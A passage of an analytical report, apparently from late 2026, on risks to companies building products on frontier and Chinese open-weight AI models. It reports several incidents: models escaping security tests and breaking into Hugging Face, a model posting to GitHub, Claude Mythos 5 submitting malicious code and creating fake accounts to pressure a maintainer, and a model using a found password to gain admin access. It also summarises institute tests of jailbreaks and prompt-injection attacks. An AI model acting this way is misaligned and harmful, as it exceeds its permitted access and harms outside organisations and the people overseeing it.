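The export order applied to only one lab, but it changed how labs release models. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between labs and the government on new models. After Anthropic's experience, refusing to cooperate looked risky. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to defy the White House.

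OpenAI's next release supports this. It showed its GPT-5.6 models to the government in advance and, on 26 June, released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked it to do so. OpenAI described this as a short-term step, and the models went on general sale in July. Its customers had to wait a few weeks, which was much less disruptive than losing a model already in use, because nobody had yet built anything on the new ones.

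Government testing before release could make products safer and reduce the risk of another sudden withdrawal. It works well only if labs know what they must show and how long the tests will take, and in June 2026 they didn't know either. Anthropic called for a transparent process, set out in law, that applies to every frontier lab. It had an obvious interest in such a process because it had the most recent grievance. Its customers have an interest too, because without published rules, a company that builds a model into its software cannot tell whether that model will still be legal next month.

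Foreign customers learned that the location of a data centre gives little protection against such an order. Amazon had offered Fable 5 from its Stockholm data centres, but a Swedish company using them lost the model at the same moment as customers in Virginia. Microsoft's move of Claude into its EU Data Boundary would make no difference either, because the order depended on who used the model, regardless of where it ran.

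It is harder to tell whether European businesses trust American suppliers less. Gartner told companies to bring forward their discussions about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or company can control without depending on a foreign government. The Decoder interpreted the order as the United States asserting control over AI and limiting other countries' access to it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argued that other countries now had a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models. All three are observers' judgements, made within weeks of the order. Sales and contract renewals in Europe before and after June would be better evidence. Microsoft's decision to turn Claude on by default there in December suggests that the company was not worried, but it is weak evidence of what its customers thought.

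Opus 4.8 was enough as a fallback in June because the order named only two models. OpenAI's and Google's models would have helped if it had named every Claude model, but those companies are American too. To protect itself against an order covering all three labs, a European company would need a supplier outside the United States or an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

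## When the lab's own conduct puts products at risk

Anthropic lost customers because of government action in March 2026, and in June government action made its best model unavailable to everyone. A lab can also endanger products built on its models by damaging its own reputation or refusing to supply a customer. In the cases so far, refusals to supply have hurt users within days, while cloud companies have mostly kept selling models from disgraced labs.

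### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale through Microsoft and Amazon. An executive at the IT services company Presidio called the incident "extremely scary" in Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

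The news came at an awkward time for Microsoft, twelve days after OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be the "preferred model" for Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *OpenAI називає GPT 5.6 «бажаною моделлю» для Microsoft Copilot 365*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's, Сизов (2026) found it unclear what the label meant, except that OpenAI's models would stay in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Cowork.

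Nobody has reported that Microsoft, Amazon or any large customer paused, removed or relabelled an OpenAI model because of the breach. The lack of reports is meaningful evidence for the two cloud companies, because they publish what they sell. Microsoft kept GPT-5.6 Sol in Foundry and passed on discounts that OpenAI announced on 30 July. From September it cut Sol's price again, by 20 per cent for input and a third for output. Amazon started selling Daybreak Blue, its version of Sol for security teams, the month after the disclosure.

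On 3 September Microsoft began selling GPT-6 Astra, a more capable OpenAI model that can operate other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. Microsoft did not mention the breach in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date, advised customers to limit the model's access and have people approve important actions, and reminded them that they were responsible for choosing suitable controls. At first, only customers in a limited-access programme could use Astra. By 14 September Microsoft had changed the announcement's title to "generally available", and it also added the model to Copilot.

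In the first week after the disclosure, the cloud companies defended open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft signed a letter on 24 July urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI added its name later. On 27 July Microsoft became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia that builds open-source security tools. Both moves could eventually make companies less dependent on closed models, but neither was a rebuke to OpenAI.

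Two days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that "models are an input", as CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reported. The remark is very weak evidence that Microsoft was distancing itself from OpenAI in response to the breach, because Microsoft had been promoting choice between models since it added Claude to Copilot.

Microsoft and Amazon are also poor judges of whether the breach should have worried anyone, because both had invested heavily in OpenAI. Customers with no investment in the lab would provide better evidence, but they leave fewer records. In Microsoft's Astra announcement, executives from the coding company Replit and the supermarket group Albertsons praise its service, but Microsoft chose whom to quote.

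Banks at least discussed the breach. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, reported that it had not affected the financial industry directly but was a warning to banks deploying agents. Cao (2026), in *OpenAI's security incident offers 3 lessons for banks*, thought it gave executives reason to reconsider some of their technology choices. Capital One joined Nvidia's alliance as one of the few founding members whose main business is banking. A bank that told its staff to stop using an OpenAI agent for a month would have had no duty to announce it, and Microsoft's catalogue would not have changed. The silence from private customers is therefore mostly due to a lack of records. It makes a large public exodus unlikely but does not rule out that some customers quietly became more cautious.

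Hugging Face itself changed models during the episode because commercial providers' safeguards blocked its security team from processing the malicious code. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) describes how the team used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to finish analysing the attack. The switch was not meant to punish OpenAI, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised the company's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

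The day before the disclosure, OpenAI described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub. On 18 August it said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026)). A slowdown like this could delay releases for integrators, but Astra went on sale 16 days after that announcement, so they did not wait long for a new model.

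State governments reacted more strongly than business customers. Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the breach, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and other users. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Microsoft was still offering OpenAI's models in Copilot that month. It is too early to tell whether California's suit will affect integrators, but it could if a court order restricts a model.

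### Anthropic after the British test and a resignation

In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic later told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that in one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

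On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic replied that it supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

Over the next two months, Microsoft expanded its use of Claude. It added Fable 5.2 to Cowork and Copilot Studio on 11 November, nine weeks after the resignation and about a month after the British institute published its findings. It also decided to turn ordinary Claude models on by default in Europe and Britain. The incidents did not stop the rollout, but Microsoft had been preparing the European change since at least the spring, so these decisions do not show that it examined the incidents and found them harmless.

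There is little evidence either way about other customers. Few companies could have reacted to the British test by dropping Mythos 5, because Anthropic sold it only to vetted organisations. But Fable 5 used the same underlying model, so a careful buyer of Fable might have wanted to know how much of the difference in behaviour between the two came from the safeguards.

### Why Grok had a slower welcome

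The clearest case of a cloud company hesitating involves Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Microsoft already sold Grok 3, but The Verge reported in August that Microsoft was introducing Grok 4 cautiously, in a private preview. Microsoft made Grok 4 more widely available in Foundry at the end of September, with its own content filters on by default.

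The General Services Administration also hesitated. Wired reported that it had been about to include xAI in a group of AI deals but dropped the company after the posts. In late September the agency signed a deal that offered Grok to each federal agency for 42 cents. The Pentagon, by contrast, announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI within a week of the scandal.

In January 2026 Grok caused another scandal by producing sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. The next month, Microsoft made Grok 4.0 generally available in Foundry and added a preview of Grok 4.1 Fast, according to daily.dev's *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft may have judged that the problem was the image tool on X, which it was not selling. But the release suggests that a lab's bad reputation alone does not keep its models out of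 a cloud marketplace.

Grok's antisemitic posts probably caused a longer delay than OpenAI's Hugging Face breach because the failures were of different kinds. A customer-service chatbot that praises Hitler would immediately embarrass the company using it, and anyone could take a screenshot. Microsoft could also respond to such posts with a filter. The breach happened during OpenAI's own testing, so customers learned less from it about what the model would do in their spreadsheets.

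SpaceX, which now owns xAI, warned its investors that Grok's output might cause "user or advertiser backlash", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. Users and advertisers on X see Grok's name, but an employee using Copilot usually sees Microsoft's name rather than that of the lab that built the model. This gives the lab some protection from public anger and gives Microsoft more to lose if an answer is offensive.

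### When Anthropic cut customers off

Anthropic has several times refused to supply Claude to a customer or a type of product.

| Who lost access | Anthropic's reason | Notice | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a coding tool, June 2025 | A reported sale to OpenAI; limited computing capacity | Less than five days | Free users lost Claude; paying users faced shortages |
| Companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, September 2025 | Security risks from foreign control | None; the rule applied at once | ByteDance's coding tool Trae dropped Claude two months later |
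| OpenCode and similar tools that ran on Claude subscriptions, January 2026 | The terms reserved subscriptions for Anthropic's own software | None | The tools stopped working with subscriptions overnight |

Windsurf had done nothing to harm Anthropic apart from discussing a sale to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other providers, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. The sale to OpenAI then collapsed. In July another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and Windsurf's users regained full access to Claude about six weeks after losing it.

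The rule on Chinese ownership applied according to who owned a company rather than where it was located, so a subsidiary in Singapore could lose Claude because its parent company was in Beijing. The Financial Times reported that an Anthropic executive expected the rule to cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Most users of a tool like Trae would have had no reason to ask who owned it until they lost access to their preferred model.

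Anthropic had better grounds for the January cut-off, because its terms already forbade using consumer subscriptions that way. Developers could still use Claude in OpenCode by paying for each request, which can cost heavy users far more. The lack of warning was harder to defend. Anthropic also had to restore the accounts of some customers whom automated abuse filters had wrongly flagged as attackers. In 2026, LLM Gateway suspended Fable 5 over a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, which may have been a similar case.

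Like Windsurf, Microsoft competes with Anthropic and is close to OpenAI. But Anthropic could easily replace Windsurf's business, but not Microsoft's data centres. Anthropic also told investors that it relies on a few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, for a large part of its revenue (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic is therefore unlikely to cut off Copilot suddenly as a competitive tactic. A start-up that builds its only product on Claude has much less protection, especially if a rival lab wants to buy it.

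### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages of its S-1 to risks. Mills counts 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Several of the warnings concern politics, including one that Anthropic's positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) says this could include investigations, selectively applied rules, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for staff. Anthropic nevertheless expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking publicly about AI policy.

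The filing also lists legal and regulatory risks that could grow: the litigation over the Pentagon's designation, a possible return of export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for testing models before release. Anthropic also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw scrutiny from competition authorities. Those authorities could change the terms on which integrators get both Claude and Anthropic's business.

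Government attitudes could affect private sales too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contract protections, whoever wins in court. Reuters saw a version of the prospectus more than three weeks before Anthropic published it. In that version, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the president's order and the designation.

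Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Claude had no part in it. Nolan quotes a warning that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. An integrator that expects a lab to compensate it after a disaster should therefore ask where the money would come from.

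### Why a risk factor is not a forecast

American securities rules require a company selling shares to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. If it leaves out an important one and the share price later falls, investors can sue, and the company may have to pay even if the omission was an honest mistake. A company rarely suffers for including a risk that never happens. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list any plausible risk, and the rules do not require them to say how likely each one is.

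Anthropic's statement that customers "could" delay purchases is a legal precaution, not a sign that Anthropic expects delays or has seen them. The length of the section is also a poor guide. The quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words on its risks, more than three times as many as Meta, which suggests that long warnings are not limited to labs in political trouble.

Statements about the past deserve more weight, because a company can mislead investors by presenting a past event as a mere possibility. Anthropic admitted that its public positions "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures. It also admitted to investors that its safeguards "have been" circumvented, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). By contrast, the warning in Business Standard about lost revenue is still conditional seven months after the Pentagon's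 designation, which is modest evidence that any losses were too small or too uncertain for Anthropic to report as fact.

Before Anthropic's S-1 appeared, a writer in The State of AI discussed a warning from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, and expected the filing to present the danger of human extinction as ordinary business risks such as regulation and liability. The filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz notes that it does so only briefly and treats most problems with the models' behaviour as routine. An integrator deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy would learn more from the test incidents Anthropic disclosed than from warnings about extinction or business risk.

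### Does a lab's bad reputation reach the product?

Business customers have good reasons to care about a lab's conduct. If OpenAI could not contain its own agents during a test, a bank may doubt OpenAI's advice on containing agents in the bank's systems. A scandal can also make a supplier hard to defend to regulators or the board. On this view, the damage should spread from OpenAI to Copilot, and perhaps to Claude.

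The alternative view is that buyers mostly compare models on capability, price and contract terms. The behaviour of Microsoft and Amazon supports this view, though their investments make them biased. Better evidence comes from the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the breach. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, when it might have expected to gain customers from OpenAI, although its revenue still grew by about 45 per cent. He blames Fable's data-retention terms, the quality of Astra and users' dislike of several Opus models.

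Quarterly revenue cannot isolate the effect of the breach, because OpenAI cut prices nine days after the disclosure and released a better model in September. Without the breach, it might have grown even faster. OpenAI may also have cut prices partly because some customers had become nervous, though nobody has produced evidence of this. Still, the revenue figures make it unlikely that reputation mattered more to most buyers than performance and price.

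Within about a day of Fable 5's launch, Microsoft barred its employees from using the model because of a clause on data retention. Nobody has reported a similar restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol, even after that model helped break into another company. Microsoft's lawyers could object to the retention clause because it might break a specific promise. The break-in involved no such clause, although it arguably revealed more about the danger of giving a model access to a company's network.

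Microsoft had already put performance ahead of loyalty to its main partner, OpenAI. According to Parekh, Charles Lamanna later said of the 2025 proposal to pay Anthropic to improve Copilot, "At the time, that was heresy." Since Microsoft was willing to pay OpenAI's competitor for better spreadsheets, it would probably take a very serious scandal for it to accept worse ones. Microsoft has also put cost ahead of loyalty. Сизов reports that it has replaced OpenAI's models with its own for some work in Word and Excel to save money.

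Buyers may also see no supplier with a better record. A customer that left OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach might well have chosen Anthropic, whose models had also entered other people's systems. When every leading lab has similar incidents, a customer may do better to restrict what the agent can reach than to switch labs. That caution would not appear in sales figures or in a list of models.

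Anthropic's fear about other labs has been partly tested. The Hugging Face breach was a serious incident at a competitor, and four months later investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had expected. The political consequences may take longer to appear, and California's suit targets only OpenAI.

A lab's conduct can put a product at legal risk even when customers don't react to it. Authors and publishers have sued Microsoft along with OpenAI over the use of books to train models, so Microsoft has to answer for its own part in court. In September 2026, Microsoft defended both the training and Copilot, telling a New York court that an expert had found only 24 matching passages in 8.2 million Copilot conversations.

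None of these incidents involved a model attacking the customers of the product it was built into. If an agent in Copilot used an employee's password to break into a supplier's network, the customer would have its own losses to consider, and Microsoft could not explain the incident as a laboratory test. The calm reaction in 2026 is therefore good evidence of how buyers respond to incidents that don't harm them, but a poor guide to how they would respond to one that did.

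## American products built on Chinese open-weight models

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps its copy whatever later happens to the lab that made it. The lab cannot switch off that copy the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. But many of the best open-weight models come from China, which American politicians consider a danger in itself.

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, released *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's foreword (2026), investigators collected documents and briefings from three companies, held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers, and received classified briefings. The companies' own records are good evidence of how they use the models, but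 the claims about Beijing's intentions are harder to check because some of the evidence is secret. The two chairmen had also already taken a side when they opened the inquiry in April.

### What the three companies use

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025).

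Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding tool with more than a million daily users. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, which it sold under its own name but built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A business that had decided to avoid Chinese models could therefore have been using one without knowing.

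DoorDash, the food delivery company, gives the harder parts of its code reviews to an American frontier model and the simpler parts to Kimi K2.6, according to Eastern Mirror. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. That is a low threshold for a company of its size, so the count is weak evidence of how much DoorDash depends on them.

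All three companies gave the committees documents and briefings. In July a DoorDash spokesperson said the company looked forward to discussing how it uses AI "safely and responsibly" (Quartz, 2026). None of the three immediately answered Smalley's request for comment on the finished report (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees called the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) found no accusation that any of them had broken the law in roughly the first 20 pages of the report.

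Nobody knows how many other American products contain these models. According to the House report, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one engineer may download a dozen models and use none, while a single download can serve millions of customers. Spending is also a poor measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing.

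### What an integrator takes on when it runs the model

Suppose an insurance company decides to run Qwen itself as an assistant for its claims staff. It downloads the weights, checks the licence and stores a copy. It then rents or buys servers with suitable chips and installs the software that feeds prompts to the model. After that, its own engineers must keep the service running and fix any security holes in that software.

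The insurer may then train the model further on old claims. This can make its answers much better, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so the insurer has to retest the refusals. It also has to choose a safety classifier, decide what to block and set up logs. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, monitoring and attack testing among the other jobs that pass to the user.

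Finally, the insurer has to maintain all this itself. The model will never change without the insurer's knowledge, so it avoids the unexpected retesting that Fable 5's customers faced in July. But if someone publishes a new way to get around the model's refusals, no lab will update a classifier for the insurer. Its own staff must learn of the method, check whether it affects them and block it.

Cloud companies offer a middle course by hosting open-weight models themselves.

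| Task or risk | Calling a lab's closed model | Open-weight model that a cloud company hosts | Open-weight model that the integrator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden withdrawal | The lab, the cloud company or a government can cut off access | The cloud company can drop the model, but the customer can run it elsewhere | Nobody can delete the copy remotely, but a government can forbid its use |
| New weakness in the safeguards | Mainly the lab fixes it | The cloud company may add a filter; otherwise the customer must | The integrator must fix it |
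| Misuse monitoring | The lab can compare activity across many customers | Depends on the cloud company's service | The integrator sees only its own users |
| Access to prompts | The lab, the cloud company or both | The cloud company | The integrator and any company whose servers it rents |

Monitoring is the hardest of these jobs to replace, because the insurer sees only the part of an attack aimed at itself. But it knows what its claims staff normally do, and it can keep every prompt without sending customers' medical details to another company. A firm's own monitoring may well be better than a lab's for an internal tool with a few hundred known users, but it will probably be much worse for a public chatbot if the firm has no security team.

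### What public institutes found

Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have tested several of these models. For companies building products on them, the institutes' results are more useful than the developers' own scores, partly because the institutes also tested safeguards.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, as a company running the model itself might. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published ways to bypass refusals. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building working attacks on software. The safeguards apparently respond more to malicious wording than to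 dangerous work.

For most office products, a more relevant danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. CAISI planted such instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 published attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. An American government evaluation in September 2025 had found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. Security varies a great deal between Chinese models, so an integrator learns more from testing the model it plans to use than from knowing its country of origin.

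*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

The British and American institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, badly protected companies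 rather than to a well-run bank.

Japan's AI Safety Institute asked GLM-5.3, released in August, to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scored the attacks out of 16. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model first averaged 0.61, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found that it had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the tasks. After they changed how their software handled the model's reasoning, it averaged 8.34, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. An insurer that ran one quick test with the wrong settings could conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

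Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic profits when customers distrust free competitors, but the public institutes' results point the same way.

### Which of the security claims concern the product

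Much of the chairmen's case is about the release of the models. Criminals can download the weights whether or not a company like Airbnb uses Qwen to answer questions about refunds, so the release would be just as dangerous if Airbnb used only American models. The chairmen's report says that someone spent an estimated $4,400 to cut a Z.ai model's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The foreword describes breaches at several South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about publishing the weights of a model that can build attacks.

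The chairmen also say the best Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Barry measured GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the gap was still six to seven months. Even a six-month gap may not be safe, since many companies take longer than that to repair their systems.

Another complaint concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models in this way (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). Distillation does not in itself make a downloaded model unsafe, but it could cause problems for companies that build products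 on these models if the US government responded with sanctions.

Hidden behaviour in a model would directly affect products built on it. Moolenaar said in Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. This is a real fault in a coding tool, but it could be an accidental effect of training a model to avoid those topics. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find, because a tester would have to guess what triggers it. American models also show Chinese influence. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent.

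Another common worry is that users' data will go to China. The committees accept that running a model in the United States, as Airbnb does through a service provider, substantially reduces that risk.

### Cost, continuity and removal

The Chinese models are cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack in the British tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that runs a model itself pays instead for servers, which cost money even when idle, so the saving is largest for companies with constant traffic, such as Airbnb. American developers also offer open-weight models, but the best of them came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

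Events in 2026 also strengthened the argument that open-weight models help companies avoid interruptions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order that took Fable 5 offline. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when commercial models' safeguards blocked its security team. Anyone who had downloaded the model could have kept working through either episode.

However, a company can count on keeping only the version it already has. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review more advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive within China. According to the House report, some new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the next Qwen model is not available in the United States, Airbnb's assistant will still work, but competitors using newer models may soon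 have a better one.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on phone masts, and DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison only modestly. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

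Finding the models may be harder than removing them. As Composer 2 showed, a company can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it to thousands of other companies. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). The chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would help identify them, regardless of one's view of China.

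### Bans in force and proposed bans

No general federal law stops an ordinary American company from running Qwen. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company but not their use of its software. In the other direction, Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to companies under Chinese control.

The bans already in force are narrower and mostly name DeepSeek. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work, with some exceptions. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025.

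The chairmen want to go much further. Two of their 12 recommendations would keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. A committee report cannot put these proposals into effect. If Congress adopted them, a contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 on a federal project would face much the same search as one that used Claude on a Pentagon project. The model would keep running until the contractor removed it, which would allow time to test a replacement. For the same reason, no government could quickly recall an open-weight model that proved dangerous. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state media outlet Global Times called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs.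 The warning about costs is probably right for companies that would otherwise choose the cheapest model.

American cloud companies have sold access to Chinese models throughout the dispute over them. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to Azure in January 2025, and Amazon later offered models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot on Bedrock. When they host a model, customers' prompts go to their servers, not to the developer in China. Although Microsoft hosted R1, its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's own app, because of worries about data going to China and about propaganda. Smith also said that Microsoft had changed the version it hosted to remove harmful side effects. He did not explain the changes, so customers have to test both the hosted and public versions to learn how they differ.

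## What surveys and service records show about reliance on one lab

The harm from a ban, a cut-off or an outage depends partly on how many businesses have a second supplier ready. Surveys and payment records suggest that most large buyers now use models from several labs, but they give much less evidence about whether those buyers could move a working task from one lab to another.

### What financial firms report

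Financial regulators ask about outside AI suppliers because one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority, gives the most recent official figures for Britain. About 100 regulated firms completed it, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a report in the Financial Times. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Three companies accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships the firms reported.

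Only 24 per cent of the firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. A bank in that position can easily sign a contract with a second lab, but it will struggle to judge whether the second model is as safe as the first. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the trade group techUK's view that sovereignty over AI rests on control and choice. By that standard, many of these firms can choose between suppliers but have little control over the systems they use.

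The Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, counted model providers separately from cloud providers. The top three cloud providers made up 73 per cent of all the cloud providers that firms named, while the top three model providers made up only 44 per cent of the model providers named. These percentages are based on the number of supplier relationships, not their size, so a lab whose model runs a bank's whole call centre counts the same as one whose model a few analysts are trying out.

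A wider survey covered 628 financial institutions, technology vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, according to *FinTech firms lead as AI becomes mainstream in finance* (Prabhudesai, 2026). The results, in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), show that 76 per cent of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent DeepSeek's. These shares add up to 183 per cent, so the average company used models from nearly two of the four labs, and at least 33 per cent must have used both OpenAI's and Google's. Nearly half of the regulators also used OpenAI, so a failure there could affect a bank and its supervisor at the same time.

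### How many businesses pay both main labs

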